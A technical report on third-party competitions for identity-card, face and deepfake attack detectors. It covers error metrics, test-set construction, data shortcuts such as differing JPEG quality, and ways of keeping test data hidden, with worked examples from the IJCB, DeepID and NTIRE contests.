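# Third-party competitions for attack detectors: sequestered test sets, open-set tracks and the limits of leaderboards

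## What a detector competition does and how errors are counted

An attack detector is a program that classifies an input, such as a photograph of an identity card, as genuine or as an attempt to deceive. Banks and online services use these programs when a new customer signs up from home by photographing an identity card with a phone. The detector has to distinguish a picture of the real card from a picture of a colour copy, a card on a tablet screen, or a card with a stranger's portrait glued over the original. Face detectors look for printed photographs, replayed videos and masks; iris detectors look for patterned contact lenses and paper prints; and speech detectors look for recorded or synthetic voices.

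A *bona fide* presentation is a genuine input, presented honestly. In a presentation attack, somebody holds a fake or altered object up to a camera or sensor. All the attacks made in one way, such as colour prints on glossy paper, form an attack species. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026) distinguishes presentation attacks from injection attacks, in which the attacker skips the camera and feeds a manipulated image straight into the software. The identity-card competitions have tested only presentation attacks.

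A third-party competition is a common test for such detectors. An organiser collects genuine inputs and attacks, keeps them from the developers, runs every entry on them and ranks the entries by their errors. Competitions for faces go back to 2011, and Yu, Komulainen and colleagues (2021) count eight international contests up to 2021 in *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions*.

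### Why results on a developer's own data do not compare

A developer who reports an error rate has usually chosen the genuine inputs, made the attacks and picked the camera. If one company reports 2% and another 4%, the lower figure may come from an easier test. With identity cards, outsiders often cannot repeat the measurement. In *First Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card*, Tapia, Damer and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published detectors and found that most of their developers had trained and tested on private images of real cards from government bodies, companies and banks. These images are not shared because of privacy concerns. The largest private collection in their list has 190,000 images of cards from 16,000 people. The public set MIDV-500 has 500 videos and 50 identities, but no genuine cards.

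Results on a developer's own data also tend to be too good. When the training and test images come from one collection, a detector can succeed by learning peculiarities of that collection, such as its camera, lighting or printer. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports that DeepPixBiS, a neural network for detecting face attacks, had an error of 0.0% on the test part of Replay-Attack, a public face dataset, after training on the rest of it. On the other datasets, its error ranged from 47.4% to 61.3%. Error here is the average classification error rate (ACER), the mean of the share of attacks accepted and the share of genuine inputs rejected. A program that accepted everything would score 50%, so DeepPixBiS did about as well as guessing on the other datasets. InternViT-6B, a large general-purpose vision model, had the lowest same-dataset error in the study,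 averaging 1.6%, but its error across datasets was still about 30 percentage points higher.

Public test sets let everyone test on the same data, but developers can also train on them, as *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) points out. A detector does better on data it was trained on than on new operational data, and readers of a published score can't tell whether the detector was trained on the test set.

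*Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023) states that error rates of this kind are "not necessarily comparable across similar tests", and that a second laboratory may fail to reproduce them. Much of the problem comes from differences between the people who make the attacks, since a tester with more skill or better materials gets more fakes past the same detector. A competition solves part of this problem by testing every entry on the same fakes, made by the same people, but its error rates still depend on those fakes. The standard adds that nobody can assume error rates measured on one set of attacks apply to another, which is as true of a competition's test set as of a developer's.

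### The identity-card series

A separate competition series for identity documents began in 2024 at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). Its organisers are Hochschule Darmstadt, a German university of applied sciences with a research group on biometrics and internet security; Fraunhofer IGD, a computer graphics research institute in the same city; and Facephi, a Spanish company that sells identity verification. They have held one edition a year from 2024 to 2026, and the third added passports to the identity cards. According to Facephi's *Joint Research Against Document Fraud in Identity Documents*, the company's research department ran all the 2026 entries on its platform. "Third party" therefore means a party other than the entrants, which may still have a commercial interest in the field, as Facephi does. Facephi also writes that no other initiative measures these detectors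 in a neutral setting. That claim seems to conflict with Microblink's *The FREUID Challenge 2026*, a contest on identity-document fraud at another conference the same summer.

The series has grown quickly. In 2024, ten teams registered and five submitted valid entries, with eight models between them. The standard for validity was modest, since two of the eight models gave every image the same score. *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 registered teams, 10 teams with valid models, and 74 submissions, including repeated attempts by the same team. *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 63 registered teams and more than 100 evaluated models. Registrations therefore rose from 10 to more than 63 in two years. The usual description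 of this growth, from 5 teams to 63, compares teams with valid entries in 2024 to teams registered in 2026. Half of the registered teams submitted no valid entry in each of the first two editions, and if the same happened in 2026, about thirty competed.

### From the call to the paper

The dated timetable on the 2025 edition's website, IJCB's *PAD-ID Card 2025* (2025), shows the usual order of work. The organisers posted the call for participation and the registration form on 10 March, limiting teams to three people, and released a set of training images a week later. But the 2024 edition supplied no training data, and neither did LivDet-Face, a 2021 face competition where each team trained on whatever it had.

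The organisers then opened an evaluation platform, which accepted entries from 31 March to 3 June. Teams submitted the detector itself. In 2024 they sent a link to a folder containing a compiled model, which read a list of image files and wrote out a list of scores. In 2025 they sent a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The organisers' server sent the program test images one at a time, and the program returned a number between 0 and 1 for each.

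The test images stay with the organiser. In 2025 there were 23,851 of them, showing cards from Chile, Guatemala, Panama and Mexico. In a face competition at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019, which Yu and colleagues describe, the teams instead received the test images without the answers and uploaded their predictions. The organiser then doesn't have to run the teams' software, but the teams can look at the test data.

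An organiser also has to decide beforehand how to score a program's crashes. In 2025, Tapia and colleagues recorded any processing error as a score of 0, which means "attack". A crash on a genuine card therefore counted as a mistake, while a crash on a fake counted as a correct detection. This may well be sensible for a bank, which should not open an account from an image it cannot process, but part of a good detection rate could in principle come from crashes.

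Then the organiser computes the errors, ranks the teams and writes a paper. The 2025 winners had their result by 20 June, the summary paper was due on 23 June, and the conference took place from 8 to 11 September. The organisers deleted the submitted models afterwards. The 2026 calendar was similar. Biometric Update's *Entries open for IJCB 2026 competition on ID card and passport forgery* gives 19 May as the evaluation deadline and 1 to 4 September for the conference in Rome. Competitors co-author the paper and describe their own systems at whatever length they like. The 2024 winner chose to remain anonymous, and one 2025 team disclosed nothing about its model, so a reader may learn that a detector did well without learning what it is.

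### The two errors

A detector of this kind outputs a score, and someone has to set the threshold that turns it into a decision. In the 2025 edition, a high score meant genuine, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 accepts every input that scores 0.5 or more and rejects the rest. In 2024 the scale was reversed, with 0 for genuine and 1 for attack. If a team had reused its 2024 code in 2025 without reversing the scores, a good detector would have rejected most genuine inputs and accepted most attacks.

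Two kinds of mistake are possible, and the names for their rates come from ISO/IEC 30107-3. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one species that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the detector classifies input $i$ as an attack and 0 if it classifies it as genuine. With $N_s$ attacks of species $s$ and $N_{bf}$ genuine inputs,

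$$\mathrm{APCER}_s = 1 - \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s} R_i, \qquad \mathrm{BPCER} = \frac{1}{N_{bf}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{bf}} R_i.$$

The first sum counts the attacks that the detector caught, hence the subtraction from 1. The second counts the honest people it turned away.

Both formulas depend on someone having decided which inputs are genuine. ISO/IEC defines a bona fide presentation as one made in the way the system's policy intends, so whoever writes the policy decides. Under the rules that IJCB published for 2026, the two tracks of the identity-card competition use different definitions. In the track with supplied training data, a card printed on PVC plastic from a template with invented data counts as bona fide. In the other track, only a real card is bona fide and a PVC card is a print attack, so accepting one is a security failure. The standard covers attacks on devices that capture biometric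 characteristics such as faces and fingerprints. An identity card is not a biometric characteristic, so the card competitions are borrowing the standard's definitions.

APCER is defined for one attack species at a time, which can change which system ranks first. In an ISO/IEC example, ten attack species are each presented 100 times. System 1 catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, while System 2 catches 85% of each. Pooled over all 1,000 attacks, System 1 has the lower error, 10% against 15%. But an attacker who discovers the tenth species gets past System 1 every time, so its error on the worst species is 100%, against 15% for System 2. If something else reliably keeps the tenth species out, System 1 is the better choice. The identity-card papers define APCER by species, as the standard does, and the 2024 paper mentions the worst case as the one to consider for a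 whole system. But Tapia and colleagues picked the 2024 winner by pooling all the attacks, and gave the results for separate species as supplementary information.

### An example by hand

Suppose a detector produces these scores, with high meaning genuine:

- ten genuine cards: 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.61, 0.57, 0.44, 0.31
- ten attacks of one species: 0.89, 0.62, 0.49, 0.38, 0.29, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11, 0.06, 0.03

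At a threshold of 0.50, the detector rejects the genuine cards that scored 0.44 and 0.31 and accepts the attacks that scored 0.89 and 0.62. At 0.70, it also rejects the genuine cards that scored 0.61 and 0.57, and the only attack it still accepts is the one that scored 0.89.

| Threshold | Attacks accepted | APCER | Genuine cards rejected | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
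| 0.70 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Both rows describe the same detector. Changing the threshold halved the number of accepted attacks but doubled the number of honest customers turned away. A BPCER of 20% therefore means little without the threshold, or at least the corresponding APCER. The threshold and its two error rates together make up the operating point.

Competitions report a few agreed operating points. The equal error rate (EER) is the error at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal, here 20%. It is convenient as a single number, though hardly any real service would choose to run at that point. The other common figures fix the APCER and read off the BPCER:

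$$\mathrm{BPCER}_{k} = \mathrm{BPCER}\ \text{at the threshold where}\ \mathrm{APCER} = \frac{100}{k}\,\%.$$

BPCER10 is thus the BPCER at an APCER of 10%, BPCER20 at 5% and BPCER100 at 1%. In the example, BPCER10 is 40%, the lowest BPCER among the several thresholds that let exactly one attack through. The identity-card papers write the general form as BPCER with the subscript AP, which can be confusing because the same subscript in the ISO standard stands for "attack potential", the capability of the attacker.

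BPCER20 and BPCER100 can't be measured exactly here, because they require an APCER of 5% and 1%, and with ten attacks the APCER can only be a multiple of 10%. To stay within either limit, the detector must let no attack through. That takes a threshold just above 0.89, which rejects six of the ten genuine cards, a BPCER of 60%. A test needs at least a hundred attacks to observe an APCER of 1%, and with exactly a hundred, that 1% is a single image.

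The detection error trade-off (DET) curve shows the errors at every operating point, with APCER on the horizontal axis and BPCER on the vertical axis, as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. Most authors stretch the axes so that small errors remain legible. A curve closer to the lower left corner is better. The EER lies where the curve meets the diagonal, and BPCER100 is the height of the curve at 1% APCER. Two curves can cross, in which case the better detector depends on the operating point. This happened at the top of one 2025 track, where the winner, the company Incode, had a higher EER than the organisers' own reference system (6.36% against 6.07%) but a lower BPCER100 (23.04% against 23.64%). The series ranks entries by AV_Rank, a weighted mean of the three BPCER figures.

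### How much an error rate moves by chance

Differences as small as Incode's raise the question of how far an error rate would shift if the organiser had happened to photograph other cards. For an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent inputs at a fixed threshold, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In the hand-worked example, a BPCER of 20% on ten cards has a standard error of 12.6 percentage points, which makes the measurement nearly useless. The unrestricted track of the 2025 edition had 5,000 genuine cards, so the same 20% there has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 5000} = 0.0057$, or 0.57 percentage points. The customary allowance for chance is two standard errors either way, which gives a range of about 18.9% to 21.1%.

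This is best treated as a lower limit, because the formula assumes that each image is an independent draw, whereas the 23,851 test images of 2025 came from 5,000 user identities, 20 card versions and four countries. A detector that fails on one version of the Panamanian card will probably fail on hundreds of images together. ISO/IEC make a similar point about attacks. Within a species, the uncertainty depends on the number of artefacts and of individuals, so a hundred more photographs of the same forged card do little to reduce it. For BPCER100, the threshold is also an estimate. An APCER of 1% on the 18,851 attacks in that track means about 190 accepted attacks, and the threshold depends on these, the most convincing fakes in the set.

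### Two meanings of "open-set"

The term "open-set" has two largely unrelated meanings in this literature. In the identity-card series, it describes the training data. The 2025 edition had a fixed-data track, in which every team trained on the same supplied images, and an "open-set" track, in which teams could train on any public or private data they could get. The organisers also use "open-set datasets" to mean public datasets. Elsewhere in biometrics, the term describes the test. *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models for Open Set Iris* (2026) uses it for experiments that hold something out of training, such as all the textured contact lenses or one entire dataset with its sensor. The face competition at the 2021 computer vision conference ICCV had an "open-set" protocol in this second sense.

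In this report, an open-set track is one that does not restrict training data, and an unseen attack is one that is new to the detector. A competition can have either without the other. The 2019 face competition supplied its training data but still tested for unseen attacks. Teams trained on three kinds of cut-out face photograph, and the test contained three others. In the last days of the contest, however, the organisers released labelled examples of the kinds in the test, so those attacks were no longer unseen. In an open-set track, the organiser usually cannot say whether an attack is unseen, because a company with a large private archive of fraud attempts may have trained on thousands of fakes very like those in the hidden test, while a university team meets them for the first time.

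## Building the test set

An organiser building a test set has to decide which attacks to include, whose cards to photograph, which devices to use, and what counts as genuine. A ranking holds only for those choices, and some of them can accidentally let a detector separate attacks from genuine cards using cues unrelated to the attack.

### Attack species and their shares

The identity-card series tests three kinds of attack. For the 2024 edition, Tapia and colleagues printed cards on glossy paper and PVC plastic, photographed cards displayed on tablets, smartphones and laptops, and made composites by swapping the face or text between two cards. In 2025 they counted 23,851 images: 5,000 genuine cards, 8,969 prints, 4,889 screen images and 4,993 composites. However, 3,000 of the prints, all on plastic, count as genuine in the fixed-data track. Tapia and colleagues describe the set as unchanged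 from 2024, when the stated total was 21,000. Without the 3,000 plastic cards the 2025 total is 20,851, so the organisers probably rounded their figures in 2024 and added those cards later.

Like injection attacks, wholly invented documents seem to be missing from the set, since under IJCB's 2026 rules every attack starts from a bona fide card. Criminals do use such documents. Das and colleagues describe OnlyFake, an underground service that sold AI-generated passports and driving licences for about $15 each, and whose operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents. A bank that mostly sees such forgeries learns little from the identity-card ranking.

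The number of images per species also matters, because a pooled error rate weights each species by its share of the attacks. *FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of invented identity cards with digital forgeries and reports results for TruFor, an existing detector of edited images. TruFor accepted 4.9% of all the forgeries in the test part. It accepted 34.7% of the face swaps but at most 0.1% of the text edits, and only 150 of the 1,085 forgeries were face swaps. If half had been face swaps, TruFor's pooled APCER would have been about 17%.

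The identity-card set has a more even mix of attack species, but a detector with a pooled APCER of 1% in the unrestricted track would still miss 3.8% of composites if it made all its errors on them. Including equal numbers of each species reduces this problem, and reporting a separate error rate for each species removes it.

A long-running series also has to add species as attackers change their methods. *LivDet-Iris*, a competition series for iris detectors that began in 2013, added three species in its 2020 edition, according to *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2020): images of dead people's irises, irises on electronic displays, and artificial or printed eyes with add-ons. As a result, the new results can't be compared directly with the old ones.

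### People, devices and document types

Many images can come from very few cards. KID34K, a public dataset modelled on Korean documents, has 34,662 images of 82 cards. The identity-card test set draws on 5,000 people but only 20 card versions, all from Latin America. Microblink's FREUID set covers seven document types from Asia and Africa, in Latin and Arabic scripts. A German bank cannot learn from either of the last two sets how a detector will handle German residence permits.

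The face challenge that Ma, Liu and colleagues describe in *UniAttackData+* covered attacks more thoroughly. It used videos of 2,875 people and simulated 54 types of attack for each person, so a detector could not learn that certain faces appear only in fakes. This produced 679,097 fake videos against 18,250 genuine ones. The imbalance does not distort APCER or BPCER, each of which uses only one class, but it would make plain accuracy misleading because a program that called every video fake would be right 97% of the time.

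Devices need the same treatment as people. For FantasyID, Korshunov and colleagues printed 362 plastic cards and captured each with two phones and an office scanner. This gave 1,086 genuine images, from which they made the forgeries. If they had scanned the genuine cards and photographed the forgeries by phone, a detector could have scored well by recognising the scanner.

### What to call genuine

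*Identity Card Presentation Attack Detection* (Ruiz, Tapia and colleagues, 2025) defines a bona fide image as an unaltered capture of a government-issued card. Privacy concerns keep most such images out of circulation, so many researchers use substitutes. MIDV-500, for example, uses 50 sample documents from Wikimedia Commons, which were printed and filmed after the word "specimen" was digitally removed. Several later datasets build on these images and treat them as genuine. If a detector correctly flags the editing, the test counts its answer as an error.

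Invented cards avoid this because nothing on them has to be erased. FantasyID has 13 designs in ten languages, with real people's faces and made-up personal details. But the designs do not follow the international standard for travel documents, and the portraits do not meet passport rules. Ruiz and colleagues also warn that a detector trained on synthetic material may learn the traces of the generation process and miss those of the attack. An organiser who wants to draw conclusions about real cards therefore needs to include some in the test, even if the rest are invented.

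### How much should be new to the detectors

If every test attack resembles the training attacks, the competition rewards teams for fitting the supplied data. If everything is new at once, nobody can tell why a detector failed. LivDet-Iris 2017 separated the conditions, and *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018) lists the best result under each:

| Test condition | BPCER | APCER |
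|---|---|---|
| Familiar types of attack and genuine image | 0.59% | 0.94% |
| Unfamiliar types | 23.80% | 3.64% |
| Different sensor | 3.36% | 14.71% |

Unfamiliar types mostly made detectors reject honest users, while a change of sensor mostly made them accept attackers. A single combined score would have hidden this difference. OULU-NPU, a public face dataset with 55 people and six phone models, also has separate protocols, each with at least one unseen condition, such as a new phone, background or attack type. Ma and colleagues instead had teams train their detectors on relatively simple attacks, then tested the detectors on more advanced ones, which is probably closer to real conditions after a detector has been in service for a year.

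In the identity-card series, much of the test set's novelty comes from the countries included. Panama was the hardest country in the 2025 fixed-data track, which Tapia and colleagues say is because the supplied training data had no Panamanian cards. That explanation may be incomplete, because Panama was also the hardest country in the track where teams could train on any data. Either few teams had Panamanian cards or the Panamanian test images are difficult for some other reason. Comparing detectors trained with and without Panamanian cards would help to show which explanation is right.

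### Accidents of data production

Genuine images and attacks usually reach the test set by different routes, and any difference between the routes can reveal the label. For example, the files may differ in JPEG compression. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A quantization table in the file sets the amount of rounding, which is slight at a quality setting of 95 and heavier at 75.

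Suppose an organiser saves the genuine photographs at JPEG quality 95 and edits copies of them in software that saves at 75. A program that reads only the quantization table and labels every image saved at 75 an attack would then have an APCER and a BPCER of zero. It would be useless in a bank, because it would accept any forgery saved at 95 and reject an honest customer whose phone saved at 75.

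A neural network can exploit the difference without reading the table, because the rounding leaves traces in the pixels. An organiser would not easily notice this from the scores, which would look like those of an excellent detector.

### The DeepID challenge

This difference appeared in the training data of DeepID, a 2025 contest on forged identity documents. Idiap, a Swiss research institute, and PXL Vision, an identity-verification company, ran it at the computer vision conference ICCV. Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues report in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* that more than 100 participants registered and 26 teams submitted working entries. The injection attacks in the contest were digital face swaps and text edits. Teams received 786 genuine and 1,572 forged images from FantasyID and could add other data.

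The organisers tested the entries on two sets. The in-domain set had 1,385 FantasyID images. The other had 20,000 images of real documents from PXL Vision, some genuine and some forged, which the organisers never released. They scored each set with F1, for which higher is better. For one class, with $TP$ images correctly assigned to it, $FP$ wrongly assigned to it and $FN$ missed,

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

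The reported figure is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size, at a fixed threshold of 0.5. In the final score, the invented cards had a weight of 0.3 and the real documents 0.7.

| Team | Invented cards | Real documents | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
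| Baseline (TruFor) | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

Only six teams beat the baseline. Sunlight, from Sun Yat-sen University in China, won by a wide margin on the invented cards but came fourth on the real documents, where UAM-Biometrics, a team from Madrid and Budapest, came first. The VISION team came third on the real documents with 0.751 but finished below the baseline overall because it scored only 0.571 on the invented cards.

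These scores are less impressive than they look. A program that labels every card as forged scores 0.688 on the invented cards, since 1,085 of the 1,385 are forgeries. Two entries on the leaderboard in DeepID's *The Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (2025) have exactly this score, and both scored 0.655 on the real documents. If they got 0.655 by rejecting every document, the baseline's 0.662 was barely better than doing the same.

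Before training, the Sunlight team found that the genuine images it was given had JPEG quality 95 and the forged ones 75. It then recompressed its training images at random qualities between 70 and 100, which makes the final quality setting a poor guide to the label, although traces of the earlier compression can survive. Korshunov and colleagues do not report whether the test images had the same difference, so it is unclear how much of any team's score on the invented cards came from compression. Rerunning the entries with all the test images saved at one quality would give a first indication.

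FantasyID has a second accidental flaw of this kind. In the test set, 786 of the 1,085 forgeries are made from cards in the training and validation data, while all 300 genuine cards are new, so any card that a detector has seen before is a forgery. A program that memorized the supplied cards, called those forged and accepted everything else would score 0.803, almost the same as the baseline, without detecting any editing. Nothing suggests that a team did this deliberately, but a network trained for many rounds on a few hundred cards could partly learn this shortcut.

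Other causes contributed to the fall on the real documents. The teams did worse even on forgeries that the organisers had made with the same tools as the training forgeries. Korshunov and colleagues attribute this largely to the change from clean captures to photographs from hand-held cameras. For other forgeries, the organisers adapted a text-editing model to the real documents, changed a single field such as the date of birth, and blended the edges. No team did better than chance on these. Incode's results may have fallen less partly because it had its own archive of about 100,000 document images.

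### The weight decides the winner

With no team first on both sets, the winner depends on the weight. If $w$ is the weight on the real documents, a team's final score is

$$S(w) = (1-w)\,F1_{\text{invented}} + w\,F1_{\text{real}}.$$

Sunlight was 0.123 ahead of Incode on the invented cards and 0.034 behind on the real documents. The two tie when $0.123(1-w) = 0.034w$, which gives

$$w = \frac{0.123}{0.123 + 0.034} \approx 0.78.$$

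Incode was 0.156 ahead of UAM-Biometrics on the invented cards and 0.035 behind on the real documents, so the two tie when the real documents have a weight of $0.156/0.191 \approx 0.82$. Sunlight therefore wins when that weight is below 0.78, Incode wins between 0.78 and 0.82, and UAM-Biometrics wins above 0.82. Weighting the sets by number of images would have put about 0.94 on the real documents and made UAM-Biometrics the winner.

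The winner of the contest's second track, in which teams had to mark the altered pixels, also depended on the weighting. Sunlight won at the official weight, but UAM-Biometrics would have won if the real documents had carried more than about 0.80 of the weight.

A weight of 0.7 seems reasonable, but it is hard to see why it would be better than 0.8. The score on invented cards measures whether a team can learn from the supplied data, and the score on real documents measures whether the result carries over to another source. If the purpose is to find a detector for real documents, the ranking should use the second score, with the first published beside it. An organiser who must combine them should fix the weight before seeing any entries and publish the range of weights over which the winner stays the same.

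### Checks before launch

An organiser can look for accidents like DeepID's by training a simple classifier on everything except the picture: file size, pixel dimensions, quantization table, camera model, date and file name. On unseen files, it should do no better than guessing. With 2,000 such files, half of them attacks, guessing gives an accuracy of 50% with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so 55% is already a warning. On the images that DeepID supplied, such a classifier would presumably have found the two JPEG qualities immediately.

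Saving every file again at the same quality fixes the header but not the traces in the pixels. It is better to pass the genuine images through the same software as the forgeries, without editing them, and save them in the same way. Microblink prints its digital forgeries and photographs them, so they too become camera images. The compression settings should also resemble those in real use. *DocQT* (2026) compares the quantization tables in public forgery benchmarks with those in documents from the insurer MAIF, and releases the insurer's tables without the documents. Organisers can use these tables to re-save their own images.

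Differences between attacks and genuine images belong in the test set if an attacker can't easily remove them. One example is moiré, an interference pattern between the screen's pixels and the camera's that often appears in photographs of screens. A difference in JPEG quality doesn't belong, because any forger can change that setting. For presentation attacks, it also helps to check the backgrounds by covering the card in every image and training a small network on what remains. If the network can tell attacks from genuine cards, the organiser has probably photographed them on different tables.

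The organiser should next check that no person or card appears in both the supplied data and the hidden test and, where possible, that no camera, screen or printer does either. For their 2025 baseline, Tapia and colleagues split the data by card, with 80% of the cards from each country in training and the other 20% in validation. Splitting by image would have let near-identical photographs of one card into both parts. The organiser can then list every person, card and camera in the test with its number of genuine images and attacks. If either number is zero, a detector may have a shortcut. In FantasyID, such a list would have shown 786 forgeries made from cards with no genuine image in the test.

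Finally, a pilot on a second source can reveal problems that the organiser did not think to look for. The organiser collects a small set of cards and attacks from other people with other equipment, then runs two or three existing detectors on both sets. A hundred genuine images and a hundred attacks are enough to expose a detector that is nearly perfect on the main set but makes errors on a quarter of the images from the second source. They are too few to separate close competitors, because an error rate of 20% measured on a hundred images has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

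## Keeping the test data hidden

A hidden test set measures how a detector handles new inputs only if no team has trained on it. To protect the data, organisers release the inputs without labels for a short time, run the teams' programs on their own machine, or keep the data permanently at an institute that accepts software all year round.

### Releasing the inputs without the labels

In the simplest arrangement, as in the 2019 face competition, teams run their detectors on the unlabelled test images using their own computers, and a website such as CodaLab compares the uploaded scores with the labels. The *Surveillance Face Presentation Attack Detection Challenge* (2023) used this arrangement. From 1 February the teams had labelled training images and unlabelled development images, and a live leaderboard showed scores for their predictions on the development images. On 24 February the organisers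 released the development labels and the unlabelled test images, and the teams had until 5 March to upload their results.

During those nine days, a team could label the test images by hand and train on them. At ten seconds each, a thousand images would take less than three hours. The team could also have its detector label the images it is most confident about, then train on those. The rules may forbid both methods, but the organiser can't detect either from a file of scores.

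Some organisers therefore rerun the best programs. Yu and colleagues describe a 2021 contest on face masks in which the teams had the unlabelled test images for ten days. The organisers then reran the leading algorithms and based the final ranking on the verified results. They also took the decision threshold from the development data, so nobody could choose it to suit the test set. A rerun exposes a team that entered its answers by hand, because its program will not reproduce them. But a program trained on hand-labelled test images will reproduce its scores perfectly, so only a test on fresh images can reveal that kind of cheating.

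This arrangement takes few resources from the organiser because the teams supply the computing power, but the organiser has to trust every team. The teams also keep copies of the images, so the set is of little use the following year. Privacy concerns usually rule out releasing images of real identity cards.

### The NTIRE 2026 deepfake challenge

A 2026 contest at NTIRE, a yearly workshop on image restoration, combined a very short release with a second, private test. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports 337 participants and 57 submissions to the final leaderboard. Participants had to recognise manipulated faces in images degraded by noise, blur, compression and similar damage. Software had either swapped the face or changed its expression and pose.

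The teams received 1,000 training images and 100 validation images, and could add any public data. A competition website scored their validation predictions without revealing the labels. The organisers kept the validation set small because they couldn't prevent teams from labelling it by hand.

Twenty-four hours before the competition ended, the organisers released 1,000 unlabelled test images and allowed each team one submission, so no team could try several versions and keep the one with the best score. A team could still label the images and train on them, and Hopf and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The teams also handed over their code and trained models, and the organisers ran the top seven on another 1,000 images that no team had seen. Their scores on this private set determined the final ranking among those seven.

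The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Final place | Team | Public test | Private test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ShallowReal | 0.9218 | 0.9168 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | INTSIG | 0.8901 | 0.8824 | 0.0077 |
| 3 | AntInternational | 0.9234 | 0.8691 | 0.0543 |
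| 4 | HCMUS-Aqua | 0.8775 | 0.8523 | 0.0252 |
| 5 | acvlab | 0.8461 | 0.8007 | 0.0454 |
| 6 | Reagvis Lab | 0.8430 | 0.7934 | 0.0496 |
| 7 | Hit Virlab | 0.8418 | 0.7620 | 0.0798 |

AntInternational led on the public test but finished third. Hopf and colleagues still saw no major shifts in the ranking, so they do not suspect that anyone tuned a detector on the test images.

### Testing the organisers' conclusion

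The order stayed much the same. Only two of the 21 pairs among the seven teams changed order, both involving AntInternational. It lost first place to ShallowReal, but that means little because its public lead was 0.0016 and the standard error of an AUC near 0.92, measured on 500 real and 500 fake images, is about 0.009. Its change relative to INTSIG is more notable, from 0.033 ahead in the public results to 0.013 behind in the private results.

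A fall of 0.054 is too large to be chance, since the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 0.015. But the private set was also harder. It added one method of making fakes and two uncommon kinds of degradation to everything in the public set. All seven teams scored lower on it, and Hit Virlab fell further than AntInternational, whose fall is unusual only compared with those of the other leaders.

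It also has an innocent explanation. The team had trained its detector on images with salt-and-pepper noise, greyscale conversion and text overlays. The public test happened to include salt-and-pepper noise, black-and-white filters and different overlays. A detector trained for those degradations would do well on the public test and lose some of its advantage when two others were added. The published results give no reason to accuse the team of tuning on the test.

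The organisers' conclusion is therefore plausible, but a stable ranking is weak evidence for it. A team that labelled the public images and trained on them could have kept a high score and its place in the ranking, because its detector would have learned the public test's fakes and degradations, most of which recur in the private set. The private test does prevent a team from reaching a high final place just by memorising the public images, and that matters more for the ranking than whether anybody tried.

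Hopf and colleagues could run a better check on their existing data by rescoring each detector on only those private images whose degradations, and forgery method if fake, also occur in the public set. Without tuning, a detector should get about the same AUC on these images as on the public test. With 1,000 images in each set, a margin of two standard errors would be roughly 0.026 for the leaders, and it would be wider if fewer images were selected. A drop well beyond that margin would be suspicious, because harder images could no longer explain it.

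The private test also had an awkward cutoff, excluding the eighth team even though its public score of 0.839 was only 0.003 below Hit Virlab's. Hit Virlab's score then dropped to 0.762 on the private test, so the eighth team might well have overtaken it. Testing ten teams would have put the cutoff at a clear gap, between the tenth team's public score of 0.8045 and the eleventh's 0.7056.

### Running the teams' programs

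The identity-card organisers run the teams' programs themselves. In 2024, teams sent links to their models, and the organisers ran them largely without automation. According to IJCB's *The First Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Cards* (2024), teams registered by email and Hochschule Darmstadt processed all the models. Tapia and colleagues gave each team that submitted a model four sample images, one genuine and three attacks, to validate the results. This was manageable because there were only eight models.

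In 2025 they moved to an automatic platform based on EvalAI, an open-source system for hosting AI competitions. An entry now went through these steps:

1. The team submitted its Docker image through the platform, following an example that the organisers had published.
2. The platform sent an evaluation request to a private server.
3. The server ran the program without an internet connection and sent it the test images one by one.
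4. The server computed the error rates and returned them to the platform, which updated the leaderboard with the team's best result.

The series' evaluation criteria required each Docker image to include its own code for finding and straightening the card. Tapia and colleagues evaluated 25 submissions from nine participants in the fixed-data track and 49 from seven in the open-set track. The 2026 IJCB rules kept the offline test and used one sequestered set for both tracks.

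A team can't label test images it never receives, but its program processes those images and could leak them. Without a network connection, the program can send data out only through the results the organiser returns to the team. If the organiser returned every individual score to seven decimal places, a program could hide pieces of a test image in the last four digits with almost no effect on its error rates. Over 23,851 images, those digits can hold about 40 kilobytes, enough for a small photograph of a card. The identity-card platform returns only the error rates, which leaves very little room for hidden data.

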